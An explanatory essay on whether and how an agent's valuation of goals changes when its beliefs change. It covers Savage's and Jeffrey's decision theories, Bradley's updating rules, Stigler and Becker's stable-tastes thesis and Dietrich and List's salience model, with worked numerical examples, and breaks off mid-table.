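# Whether and how an agent's valuation of a goal changes when its beliefs change

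## What can change in a goal's value when beliefs change?

Agents (anything that can deliberate and act, most often people) often change what they pursue after they learn something. A student who hears that a university has become more selective, for example, may decide not to apply. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether learning and reasoning change only what an agent's basic values recommend, or sometimes change those values too. The answer matters for predicting what an agent will do next, and it depends on what we mean by a few terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

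### Beliefs, desires and the numbers for them

A belief is about how things are, while a desire is about how the agent would like them to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) likens beliefs to declarative sentences, which are true if they match the world, and desires to imperatives, which are fulfilled if the world changes to match them. On the most widely held theory, someone who desires something is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about. So if Nora desires tea, what she does depends on where she thinks the tea is. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to things seeming good, to attention or to learning from reward.

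Here, a *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent is disposed to bring about. An *intention* adds a commitment. For example, someone may want above all to go to the cinema tonight without having decided to go. The philosopher Michael Bratman (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) describes intentions as attitudes that control conduct, that we tend to keep without reconsidering, and that we use to reason about means. An agent that has formed an intention may therefore carry on for a while after new information has made its goal less worth pursuing.

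Decision theorists represent beliefs and desires with numbers. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A *utility* is a number for how much the agent wants a fully described outcome. Utilities come from *preferences*, which are comparisons in which the agent wants one thing more than another or wants both equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If you are indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, so we could equally well set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. A utility of zero therefore doesn't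 mean that the agent is indifferent to the outcome. The scale fixes only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which is all the calculations below need.

Describing a goal's value with a single number leaves out some distinctions. Burdman (2025) argues that desires can be stronger or weaker along several dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cares about a child's welfare and may be readier to act on it when wide awake than when very sleepy, without caring any more or less. So a change in how hard an agent tries is, by itself, weak evidence that the agent values the goal differently.

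### What it is worth to try

The philosophers David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, work through the case of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. Making the effort and getting in has a utility of 20. Making the effort and failing has a utility of −10. Not applying has a utility of 0. The applicant's credence that the university would accept them is 0.4. The expected utility of applying is the average of the two possible results, weighted by credence:

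0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2

Two is more than zero, so an agent that maximises expected utility applies. Now let the applicant read that competition has stiffened, so that the credence falls to 0.3:

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = 6 − 7 = −1

The applicant stops applying because the news moved their credence across the threshold of one third. None of the three utilities has changed, so the applicant still wants a place exactly as much as before.

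The figure of 20 runs together how good it would be to have the place and how much it costs to apply. If applying costs 10 whatever the result, then the place itself is worth 30. Call this the *attainment value*: how good the agent expects it to be to have reached the goal. The *pursuit value* is how worthwhile it is to try:

pursuit value = (credence in success × attainment value) − cost of trying

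For the original applicant, this gives 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2, as before. The formula assumes that the cost is the same in success and failure, and that nobody gets in without applying. Separating the parts makes it easier to see how many different events lead to the same decision.

| What happens to the applicant | Credence in success | Attainment value | Cost | Pursuit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
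| Learns that competition is stiffer | 0.3 | 30 | 10 | −1 |
| Learns that the forms take longer | 0.4 | 30 | 13 | −1 |
| Learns that the best teachers have left | 0.4 | 20 | 10 | −2 |
| Comes to care less about scholarship for its own sake | 0.4 | 20 | 10 | −2 |

News about competition or paperwork lowers the pursuit value but not the attainment value. News about the teachers lowers the attainment value, because the applicant now expects to gain less from a place at the university. In the bottom row, the applicant's beliefs about the university are the same, but what they want for its own sake has changed. The last two rows contain the same numbers, and in both the applicant doesn't send the application. Most of the dispute is about whether, and how, learning something could cause the kind of change in the bottom row.

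The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives an everyday example of each of these two kinds of belief. Someone who believes that fluoride prevents cavities may prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may well abandon that preference if they stop believing this. Someone who hopes to win a trip to Florida will care less about winning if they come to expect bad weather there, because the weather affects what the trip would be like, though not their chance of winning it.

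In the toothpaste case, the bad news about fluoride lowers the chance of getting healthy teeth by using the toothpaste. It therefore also lowers the attainment value of owning the toothpaste, which is now less useful. Goals come in chains, and a change in the chance of reaching one goal changes the value of the one before it. News can also add a goal to the chain. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on machine learning, gives the example of a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend. Fixing the bicycle becomes the immediate goal, while the original destination stays the same.

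### Derived and fundamental preferences

A change in belief can change how much you value a means to a goal while your desire for the goal stays the same. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, someone offers you a choice of two lottery tickets. You have no reason to favour either until you learn that 12345, the number you can see on the left-hand ticket, has won. Your credence that the left ticket is the winner jumps from something like 0.001 per cent to 99.999 per cent (it stops short of certainty because you might have misperceived something), and you now clearly prefer that ticket. You wanted a winning ticket all along but didn't know which one it was.

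The preference for the left ticket is a *derived preference* because it follows from another preference together with a belief. A *fundamental preference* is not based on other preferences together with beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli offer two ways to find fundamental preferences. One is to ask which mental states support which others. The other is to keep asking the agent for a justification until the agent says that they just like this more than that. Strohmaier and Messerli assume that the two methods agree in a well-functioning mind, though they call this assumption optimistic.

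The same distinction applies to goals. Getting the left ticket is an *instrumental goal*, which the agent has because it believes the ticket serves another goal. A *final goal*, often called a "terminal goal", is one the agent wants for its own sake. "Derived" is slightly broader than "instrumental" because it also covers goals that are instances of another goal. For example, someone who wants to be civil, and therefore wants not to yell at a drunk under the window, regards keeping quiet as an instance of civility, not a means to it.

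Which preferences are fundamental varies from person to person. One believer wants to obey God because they want to do good and think that God commands it, while another wants to do good because they want to obey God. A preference may also be both fundamental and derived. A citizen may prefer democracy for itself and also because they think it is better at fighting corruption. If they learn that it is no better at fighting corruption, they lose that reason but still prefer democracy for itself.

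Some philosophers doubt that anything is fundamental in this sense. Richard Bradley points out that even a liking for chocolate over strawberry ice cream is contingent on beliefs, and that we would not want wealth if it aroused such envy that others tried to kill us. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that if every preference rested on a further one, preferences would form either an infinite series or a circle. A finite brain cannot store an infinite series, and a circle looks like bad reasoning. For example, it is odd to justify a career in philosophy by a love of thought over money, and then to justify the love of thought by the preference for the career. They concede that a brain might instead store a procedure for generating preferences, and that not everyone rejects circles. Even so, the doubt is less damaging than it looks, because a preference can depend on beliefs, in that learning something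 would change it, without being derived from anything.

Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who has always loved social events but loses the taste for company after receiving a letter about a loved one's death. The information in the letter caused the change, but it isn't evidence that parties serve some deeper purpose less well than the person had thought. They count this as a change in a fundamental preference, and conclude that showing that information caused a change doesn't show that the change was in a derived preference.

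The derived structure, at least, does not seem unique to people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, value some states for where they lead. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two end states, and set chances of getting from each start to each end. For example, one start might have a 70 per cent chance of leading to the good ending, and the other a 20 per cent chance. If a model values the starting states in line with the endings they are likely to produce, its preferences have an instrumental structure. The paper reports an increasingly good fit and interprets it as a sign of emerging goal-directed planning. But the test compares values at a single moment, so it does not show whether a model would revise its valuation correctly on learning that the 70 per cent chance had become 20 per cent.

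### Where the disagreement lies

Nobody in this debate denies that derived preferences change with beliefs. One view, which in its philosophical form goes back to David Hume, holds that these are the only preferences beliefs can properly change. On this view, beliefs determine what to want as a means to, or an instance of, something already wanted, but not what to want for its own sake.

On the other view, final goals can be revised too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposals for how. Michael Smith holds that believing you would want to give money to poor countries if you were rational tends to produce a desire to give for its own sake. This is hard to assess, because the new desire might only be an instance of an older desire to do what is rational, and the two are hard to tell apart by introspection. Henry Richardson holds that setting final ends is part of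 reasoning. Timothy Schroeder instead explains new final goals through reward-based learning, without reasoning. A small child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and because the mother's presence regularly comes before both, the child comes to want her presence for itself.

Whether final goals change when agents learn things is a separate question from whether such a change can ever be a reasonable response to what they learn. A follower of Hume can accept that a final goal changed in the bereavement case and still hold that no belief made the loss of interest in company rational. Some economists deny that basic tastes change at all. On their view, the bereaved person must have acquired a new belief, perhaps that parties will no longer be enjoyable.

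The two views can predict different behaviour. An agent whose derived values alone have changed should return to its old course once its old beliefs return, while an agent that has acquired a different final goal need not. Suppose both applicants in the bottom two rows of the table are told that the best teachers have come back. For the one who stayed away because of the teachers, the attainment value returns to 30 and the pursuit value to 2, so that applicant applies. The one who had come to care less about scholarship never thought that the teachers had left, and still does not apply. A single refusal to apply would not distinguish the two applicants, and even a longer record may not. Strohmaier and Messerli warn that models with and without fundamental change might predict the same behaviour and still differ profoundly in how they describe the agent.

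## How is a goal's value recalculated after learning something?

The applicant who heard that the best teachers had left could work out the new, lower value of a place at the university from what they already wanted and what they now believed. Decision theorists have two standard ways of doing this calculation, one from the statistician Leonard Savage and the other from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The two methods differ over which things have a value.

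### Savage and Jeffrey

Savage's theory, which he published in 1954, keeps the objects of belief and desire apart. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, *states* are features of the world that the agent cannot control and is uncertain about, while *outcomes* are the good or bad things that ultimately matter to the agent. An *act* pairs every state with an outcome. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, pairs rain with a miserable wet stroll and dry weather with a very comfortable one. The expected utility of an act is a sum (written Σ) over the states:

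expected utility of an act = Σ (credence in the state × utility of the act's outcome in that state)

The calculation for the university applicant had this form, with the university's willingness to accept them as the uncertain state.

In Savage's theory, a final goal is an outcome or a group of outcomes, and whatever the agent does to reach it is an act. Some goals are neither. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that you might simply want the university to be disposed to accept you, but that is a state, and Savage's agents have no preferences about states. Savage also requires an outcome to be equally good in every state. A trip to Florida doesn't qualify because a hurricane would spoil it, so we have to split it into two outcomes, a sunny trip and a stormy one. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, does something similar for someone who would rather earn $1,000 than steal it. We can always split an outcome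 this way, but then the trip itself, which most people would call the goal, has no utility of its own.

Jeffrey's theory, which he developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker in the 1960s, gives a value to every proposition, meaning anything that could be true or false, as long as the agent doesn't regard it as impossible. You can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, Jeffrey notes, even though you know you cannot affect the weather. The value of a proposition is its *desirability*:

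des(X) = Σ u(w) × P(w | X)

Here w is a possible world, meaning a way things could be, specified in every respect that matters to the agent. Its utility is u(w), and P(w | X) is the agent's credence in w given that X is true. So the desirability of X is the average utility of the worlds in which X is true, weighted by how likely each world is given X.

Any goal G is a proposition in this theory. Its desirability is close to its attainment value, except that it also counts whatever the agent expects to come along with reaching G, such as the effort of applying. Trying for G is a different proposition, and its desirability is the pursuit value:

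des(try) = P(G | try) × des(G and try) + P(not G | try) × des(not G and try)

With the applicant's original figures this gives 2, as before.

| | Savage | Jeffrey |
|---|---|---|
| What has a value | Outcomes and acts | Every proposition with a credence above zero |
| Where a goal sits | A final goal is an outcome; the means to it are acts | Every goal is a proposition, whether final or instrumental |
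| What learning changes | Credences in states, and so the expected utility of acts | Credences, and so the desirability of propositions |
| What learning leaves alone | The utility of each outcome | The utility of each complete world |

Jeffrey's theory is usually more convenient for tracking a goal's value as beliefs change, because it gives the goal its own number, which can rise or fall.

### Learning a fact for certain

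Suppose an agent becomes certain of a fact A and learns nothing else. The standard rule for updating beliefs is *conditionalisation*: the new credence in X is the old credence in X given A. Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, worked out what happens to desirability:

new des(X) = old des(A and X)

*A note on the scaling of desirability*, by Wolfgang Schwarz, derives the desirability of X after an agent learns A. The new probability P(w | X) equals the old P(w | A and X). If we put this into the formula for des(X) and leave every u(w) unchanged, the new desirability of X equals the old desirability of A and X together.

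When an agent learns something, the goal's new value is one the agent had already given to a more specific proposition, the goal combined with what it learned. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) gives the example of a dinner guest who would rather bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish, and red if they are serving meat. After phoning to ask, the guest only has to adopt the preference they already had for that menu.

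### Two ways for a belief to matter

A belief can affect a goal's value because it is about what the goal leads to. Suppose someone buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent tooth decay. They value healthy teeth at 10 and decayed teeth at 0, fluoride toothpaste costs them 1 more than the plain kind, and they put the chance of healthy teeth at 90 per cent with fluoride and 60 per cent without. The fluoride toothpaste is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to them, and the plain kind 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they stop believing that fluoride does anything, they put the chance at 60 per cent with either. They still value healthy teeth at 10, but the fluoride toothpaste is now worth 5, so they buy the plain kind.

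A belief can also matter because it concerns circumstances that X does not influence. Suppose that a sunny trip to Florida is worth 10 to someone, a trip during a hurricane is worth −6, and staying at home is worth 0. With a hurricane risk of 10 per cent, the trip is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−6) = 9 − 0.6 = 8.4

A forecast then raises the risk to 70 per cent:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−6) = 3 − 4.2 = −1.2

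They would now rather not go. The break-even point is a risk of 62.5 per cent. They like sunshine and dislike hurricanes exactly as much as before, but the attainment value of the trip has changed.

Jeffrey's formula works the same way in both cases. If X is better with Y than without it, then X becomes more desirable when Y becomes more likely given X. The cases differ in practice because news about fluoride doesn't change the value of the alternative, plain toothpaste, while news about the weather may also change the value of staying at home. If the traveller lives in the hurricane's path, and a hurricane at home would be worth −8, then at a 70 per cent risk staying at home is worth −5.6. The trip is still the better choice, even though its value is −1.2.

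Whether a better chance of sun makes the Florida trip more desirable depends on how much the trip adds in each kind of weather. Bradley's calculation takes this into account, but the informal rule that comes before it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, considers only sunny weather. According to that rule, a better chance of sun makes the trip more desirable if going is better than not going when it is sunny. The rule fails for a storm-chaser who values a sunny trip at 10, a stormy one at 20 and staying at home at 0. The storm-chaser would rather go than stay if it is sunny, but a sunny forecast makes the trip less attractive because a stormy trip is worth more.

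Desirability measures how good it would be to learn that X is true, which can differ from how good it would be to make X true. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, so that smoking would be a sign of cancer risk rather than a cause of it. (Smoking does in fact cause cancer.) Jeffrey considers a smoker who believes Fisher. This smoker puts the chance of cancer at 9.3 per cent if they continue and 2.5 per cent if they quit, since quitting would suggest that they have the harmless version of the gene. On Jeffrey's figures, quitting is more desirable by 1.8. But if the smoker found out which version they had, continuing would become more desirable, by 4.2 with the bad version and by 4.96 with the good one, because the risk would then be the same whether or not they quit.

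Here, learning either of two facts would reverse the preference, and the smoker can work this out beforehand. Jeffrey responds that quitting isn't a genuine option for people who think their genes have already settled the matter. Causal decision theorists instead calculate a separate figure for how choiceworthy an act is. As Schwarz notes, they start from the same utilities of worlds but weight them by what would happen if the agent acted, not by what the act would be evidence of. The two figures will normally agree for toothpaste and holidays.

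### Evidence that falls short of certainty

The hurricane forecast did not make anyone certain of anything, so simple conditionalisation does not apply to it. Jeffrey thought that most evidence is like this. He describes seeing a man on Broadway with his wife who turned out to be Mayor Dinkins of New York. There were police and cameramen, the man shook their hands, and someone gave them Dinkins badges. By the end they had no doubt who he was, but Jeffrey could not name any statement about what they saw or felt that they first became certain of and then reasoned from.

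His more general rule, *Jeffrey conditionalisation*, starts from a list of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Experience changes the agent's credences in these, and the rest follows:

new P(X) = Σ old P(X | Aᵢ) × new P(Aᵢ)

The rule is correct when the agent's credences *given* each possibility don't change, a condition Jeffrey calls rigidity. For instance, the forecast changes how likely a hurricane is, but not how likely the airport is to close if there is one.

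Bradley extends this to desirability. The new desirability of X is

new des(X) = Σ old des(X and Aᵢ) × new P(Aᵢ | X) − k

where k is the same number for every X, so it cannot affect which of two things the agent prefers. Without k, this is the Florida calculation at a 70 per cent risk. One condition for using it is that the agent's preferences given each possibility stay the same. Our traveller must dislike a trip in a hurricane as much after the forecast as before it. Bradley proves that if an agent satisfies this condition, along with the axioms of Jeffrey's theory and a technical assumption, then a more general rule describes the change. That rule, however, leaves open how desirable each possibility Aᵢ itself becomes. To reach the formula above, Bradley adds a principle: a change in how likely the possibilities are should not alter how desirable they are relative to one another. If he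 hears which course his head of department is likely to give him, for instance, he should still prefer teaching decision theory to teaching logic by as much as before. He argues that the formula is the simplest and most natural one that fits this principle, not that it is the only one.

Bradley shows that changes of this kind are reversible as long as no possibility drops to a credence of zero, which bears on the test for telling a derived change from a fundamental one. If the forecasters withdraw their warning and the risk returns to 10 per cent, the trip is worth 8.4 again. If an agent's beliefs return to what they were but its preferences don't, the agent has either learned something else in the meantime or changed in a way the rule does not cover.

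The rule covers only changes in attitude that follow rationally from the content of what is learned. Attitudes can change in several other ways. For example, Bradley observes that learning there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may well alter attitudes that the information alone would not have changed.

News about what an act would lead to raises another difficulty. Bradley's separate rule for such news, *Adams conditioning*, changes the agent's credence in a result given the act, but not the credence in the act. This suits the toothpaste case, but if I learn that taking the bus would make me late, I also become less likely to take it, so both credences have to change.

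In an example from Bradley, some friends who are keen sailors invite him to the seaside. He likes the seaside and their company, but would rather stay at home than go sailing, so he declines. Then he hears on the radio that high waves are keeping all boats ashore. If his friends go, they won't sail, so joining them now looks very attractive. But they have probably heard the same news, and if so they are less likely to go. Being at the seaside without them is the outcome he likes least, so he stays at home. The radio report first raises and then lowers the value he places on the outing, while his ranking of the possible outcomes stays the same.

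### Why the numbers can move when nothing has changed

The k in Bradley's formula comes from a choice about where to put zero. Many users of Jeffrey's theory give a desirability of zero to anything that is certain to be true, because it is no news. Suppose our traveller thinks they are equally likely to go to Florida or stay at home, and believes home is safe from the hurricane. At a 10 per cent risk, the average of 8.4 for the trip and 0 for home is 4.2. If we make this average the zero point, the trip is worth 4.2 and staying at home −4.2. At a 70 per cent risk, the average is −0.6, so the trip is worth −0.6 and staying at home 0.6.

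On this scale, the value of staying at home has risen from −4.2 to 0.6, although nothing about being at home has changed. On both scales, the trip is ahead by 8.4 before the forecast and behind by 1.2 after it. Anyone who tracks an agent's goals over time should therefore compare the gaps between options rather than single values.

Overlooking this has caused real confusion. Schwarz discusses an argument by Orri Stefánsson that once you have learned A, it is no longer news and must have a desirability of zero, which seems to contradict Jeffrey's formula, on which learning A leaves the desirability of A where it was. Schwarz replies that the argument combines two scales, and that asking which is correct is like asking whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. (The disputed identity also comes up in the debate over David Lewis's argument about whether desires are beliefs about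 what is good.)

Jeffrey wrote his 1977 note in response to a similar puzzle, which Bolker and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had put to him. Suppose you decide to do something because it is desirable, and become certain that you will do it. Doing it is then no longer news, so it is worth no more than any other certainty, and you seem to have lost your reason for doing it. Bradley answers that you still have that reason. As you become more confident that you will act, the value of acting moves towards zero, but the value of not acting falls by the same amount, so the difference that justified the decision stays the same. Once you are fully certain, there is no alternative left to compare.

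### Requirements on preference change without numbers

Exact utilities and credences are a lot to attribute to an agent. The computer scientists Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, use only two rankings of possible worlds, one by how plausible the agent finds them and one by how much the agent likes them. In their main example, someone wants to eat a plate of sushi and then learns that the fish is old. Before and after the news, they rank eating fresh sushi above not eating, and not eating above eating old sushi. To decide whether they want to eat, they compare the most plausible worlds in which they eat with the most plausible worlds in which they don't. Before the news, the sushi is fresh in the most plausible worlds in which they eat, so they prefer to eat. After the news, it is old in the most plausible worlds in which they eat, so they prefer not to.

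Lang and van der Torre propose that, in a reasonable change of preference, someone who wants something to be true should still prefer it to its opposite after learning whether it is true. For example, a candidate who loses an election should still prefer winning. (Jeffrey's formula cannot express this, because the candidate now gives winning a credence of zero, which leaves its desirability undefined.) The requirement holds if learning this does not change the order of plausibility among the worlds where the thing is true, or the order among the worlds where it is false. This condition plays the same role here as rigidity does for Jeffrey and Bradley.

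News that someone already expected can still change what they want. Lang and van der Torre show that ruling this out requires a much stronger assumption, that hearing something you already expected leaves your whole ranking of plausibility unchanged. Their counterexample is abstract, but we can put it in terms of the weather. Someone expects to stay in and expects sun, but thinks that if they did go out, it would rain. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes as going out in the sun, staying in on a sunny day, going out in the rain, and staying in on a rainy day. At first they prefer to stay in, because they are comparing a sunny day indoors with a wet one outdoors. After learning that it will definitely be sunny, as they expected, they prefer to go out.

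Under a weaker requirement, your preference should survive the news if you expected it both supposing you get what you want and supposing you don't. In the weather example, the person did not expect sun supposing they went out, so the requirement does not protect their preference. If you merely had not ruled the news out in either case, Lang and van der Torre can guarantee that the preference survives only on their strictest reading of "prefer", where each of the most plausible worlds in which you get what you want is better than each of the most plausible worlds in which you don't.

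### What has to stay fixed

All of these calculations assume that the agent's valuation of complete worlds does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a restriction on Jeffrey's model. Bradley's rule for belief-driven change has the same restriction, and Lang and van der Torre's rule assumes a fixed ranking of worlds. In Savage's model, outcomes keep their utilities. The formulas give the value a goal should have after learning if the agent's basic values have not changed, but they don't show that those values never change.

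The assumption is easier to satisfy when worlds are described in more detail. Lang and van der Torre note that if the description includes only whether the sushi is eaten, and not whether the fish is fresh, the person's ranking of worlds changes when they hear the news. If the description also includes freshness, the ranking stays the same. Economists and philosophers dispute whether a richer description can account for every apparent change of taste.

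Lang and van der Torre set aside the case of someone who tires of one brand of mustard and starts to prefer another, which they treat as a change in taste. They find it harder to classify the case of Alice, who is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality. She then wins ten million dollars in a lottery, and quality becomes more important to her. If the description of the world includes Alice and her bank balance, she may have wanted the same things all along, and the win has only changed which world she is in. If the description covers only the flats, her tastes have changed.

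## Can every change of goal be explained by a change of belief?

If a fuller description of the outcomes can turn a change of taste into a change of circumstances, perhaps basic tastes never change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. In their view, an economist who explains new behaviour by a new taste should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including subtle changes that come from new information or skill. They accept that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable and similar, and ask readers to judge the assumption by how much it helps to explain.

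### How tastes could stay the same

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people want "commodities" such as prestige or the appreciation of music, which each household produces from goods, time and skill. The commodities are final goals, and the goods people buy are only means to them. Nobody sells prestige, but it has a *shadow price*, which is the household's cost of producing one more unit.

Advertising shows how this works when beliefs change. Suppose someone buys jewellery for the sake of prestige:

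prestige = g(A) × amount of jewellery

g(A) is the amount of prestige the buyer believes each piece gives, which depends on the amount of advertising, A. The shadow price of prestige is the price of a piece divided by g(A). Suppose a necklace costs 200 and the buyer expects 10 units of prestige from it, so each unit costs 20. An advertising campaign then persuades them to expect 16 units, and the cost per unit falls to 12.50. If prestige from an expensive fur still costs 20 a unit, they now buy the necklace. They want prestige as much as before, and the theory works equally well if the advertisement has misled them.

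The maker could now charge 320 for the necklace, and a unit of prestige would then cost 20 again. Stigler and Becker conclude that firms can profit from advertising even when many other products supply the same commodity, and that stiffer competition of this kind may increase the incentive to advertise. In the conventional analysis, firms in perfectly competitive markets gain nothing by advertising. Stigler and Becker's conclusion depends on the assumption that a firm in a crowded market can make its product stand out as easily as any other firm can.

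Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" explains addiction through the effects of past consumption rather than through belief. Practised listeners get more appreciation out of an hour of music, so each unit of appreciation takes them less time and they consume more of it. Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use increases the amount needed to produce the same euphoria. Suppose a user at first needs one dose for each unit of euphoria and takes ten doses. Later, each unit takes two doses. If the user cuts back to eight units, they take sixteen doses, so heroin use has risen although euphoria has fallen and the taste for it is the same. If they had cut back to four units, they would have taken eight doses, fewer than at first.

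Stigler and Becker therefore argue that people become addicted to heroin because their demand for euphoria responds little to its cost, not the other way round. They predict that a tax will reduce use relatively little for a harmful addiction and a lot for a beneficial one. Neither the listener nor the heroin user has to learn any fact. So even if tastes never change, some changes in what people pursue come from changes in their skills or bodies rather than their beliefs.

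### What learning cannot do

Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that heroin changes only the cost of euphoria. They hold that preferences are brain states, and heroin interferes with the brain, so it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference unchanged. They make the same argument about growing up and pregnancy. Anyone who claims that tastes are stable needs to explain why these events don't change them, and Stigler and Becker do not explain this.

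Stigler and Becker also say that no other approach is comparably general and powerful. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that, taken literally, this is wrong, because a model in which tastes can change usually includes stable tastes as a special case. The better argument is that stable tastes give simpler explanations. But Stigler and Becker's explanation of addiction needs an unobserved commodity, a stock of past consumption and a particular kind of demand, so it isn't obviously simpler than saying that using heroin makes people want it.

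Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares models that let different things vary. In the most restrictive, only the agent's information changes. A model based on Jeffrey conditionalisation also lets prior beliefs change, while basic desires remain fixed. The third, *generalised conditioning*, lets all three change. If beliefs happen to stay the same, its rule for desirability is

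new des(X) = old des(X) + Σ P(Aᵢ | X) × (new des(Aᵢ) − old des(Aᵢ))

where the Aᵢ are possibilities that the agent has come to value differently. Take the outgoing person who lost the taste for company after a bereavement. Suppose they valued a party at 8 and an evening in the library at 3, and put the chance of company at 90 per cent at the party and 20 per cent in the library. If the desirability of company drops by 10 and that of being alone stays the same, the party loses 9 and the library loses 2. The party is now worth −1 and the library 1, so they go to the library, although none of their credences has changed.

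Someone who thinks tastes are stable would have to find a hidden change of belief here. Bradley replies that assuming such a change may be just as ad hoc as assuming a change of taste, and no better constrained by evidence.

Learning also cannot produce every pattern of change. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, point out that an agent who revises beliefs by Bayes's rule can come to believe only what it already gave some credence. Such an agent also has no reason to restrict its own later choices. Someone fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. If going in merely gave him accurate information, he could expect to choose at least as well inside as outside, and would have no reason to stay out.

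Dietrich and List add that facts learned for certain stay learned, so a person who keeps switching between two preferences would have to learn a new fact at every switch. This is less of a problem for Jeffrey conditionalisation, because changes based on uncertain evidence can be reversed.

### Adding detail to the outcomes

Someone who claims that tastes are stable can always defend the claim by describing the outcomes more finely. Suppose a person chooses coffee over tea on Monday and tea over coffee on Tuesday. If the outcomes are "coffee on Monday", "tea on Monday", "coffee on Tuesday" and "tea on Tuesday", a single fixed ranking fits both choices. But a different fixed ranking would have fitted if the person had chosen coffee on both days, or tea on both days. The claim is then true by definition, since no choice could have counted against it, and the ranking doesn't help us predict what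 the person will drink on Wednesday.

Stigler and Becker partly avoid this problem because they restrict which details may be added. They complain that changes of taste offer "endless degrees of freedom", whereas explanations based on price must fit the rule that people buy less of something when it costs more. Their account of fashion also makes predictions. If people follow fashion to gain social distinction, there should be more of it in goods that other people see and that wear out quickly, so they expect more fashion in furniture than in housing, and none in car pistons. Adding "on Tuesday" to the description of a cup of tea yields no such prediction.

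The thesis therefore seems more useful as advice to researchers than as a claim about the mind. Stigler and Becker come close to saying so when they call their hypothesis "trivial" because it only recommends applying standard economic logic as widely as possible. Strohmaier and Messerli think the advice is worth having. Someone who attributes the disappearance of shoulder pads to a change in taste might never notice that people had worn them to stand out.

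Another problem with adding detail, as Dietrich and List observe, is that the agent would need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described outcomes. Keeping tastes fixed makes the theory simpler, but it then has to attribute far more complexity to the agent's mind.

### Preferences that depend on what is salient

Dietrich and List's own model explains a change of preference as a change in which properties of the options motivate the agent. They call these properties *motivationally salient* and the set of them the agent's *motivational state*, M. For example, someone who has had gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

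The agent also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties and stays fixed. The agent likes option x at least as much as option y in state M exactly when

(the properties in M that x has) ≥ (the properties in M that y has)

where ≥ is the weighing relation. In their main example, cakes can be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The agent ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then having neither property. This one ranking yields different preferences in different states:

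| Salient properties | The agent's preferences |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy cake, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | Any sweet cake over any plain one |
| Health only | Any healthy cake over any unhealthy one |
| Neither | Indifferent between all four |

So an agent can go from preferring the plain healthy cake to preferring the sweet unhealthy one without learning anything about either. They may know all along that the sweet cake is unhealthy, but stop caring that it is.

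Dietrich and List prove that a fixed weighing relation exists if two conditions hold. First, the agent is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. Second, when a new property becomes salient, the agent's preference between two options that both lack it does not change. They assume that whenever two motivational states are possible, the state containing only the properties they share is also possible.

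The model would explain nothing if we could choose the motivational state after seeing the behaviour. A full test needs separate hypotheses about which states are possible, which situations produce them and how the agent weighs the properties. But even a partial hypothesis can be proved wrong. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, the agent can sort options into at most eight levels of preference (2 × 2 × 2), so someone who consistently distinguished nine levels would refute the hypothesis.

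Strohmaier and Messerli object that the weighing relation is too rigid. Suppose a student ranks every combination of salient properties that includes "lots of mathematics" below having no salient properties at all. Whatever becomes salient, this student can never prefer a mathematical physics course to a medicine course with a great professor and little mathematics. Yet people do sometimes grow to love mathematics. Strohmaier and Messerli also argue that the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference, in which case the preferences that change are derived ones. Dietrich and List allow for a similar reading, on which the agent has stable preferences over the options *as perceived*. On that reading, their model is closer to Stigler and Becker's than it first appears, because the agent still has something like a fixed taste, though the agent's preferences can now change without new information.

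### One changed preference and the rest

Someone who tires of one brand of mustard may have to revise their ranking of the other brands too. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson modelled this kind of adjustment. He represents an agent's preferences as a set of comparisons. When a new comparison is added, the agent restores consistency while changing as little else as possible. The model doesn't cover why the first preference changed.

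Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates the problem with restaurants. Someone prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying the menus again, they prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three complete rankings without ties fit the new preference:

| New ranking | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|
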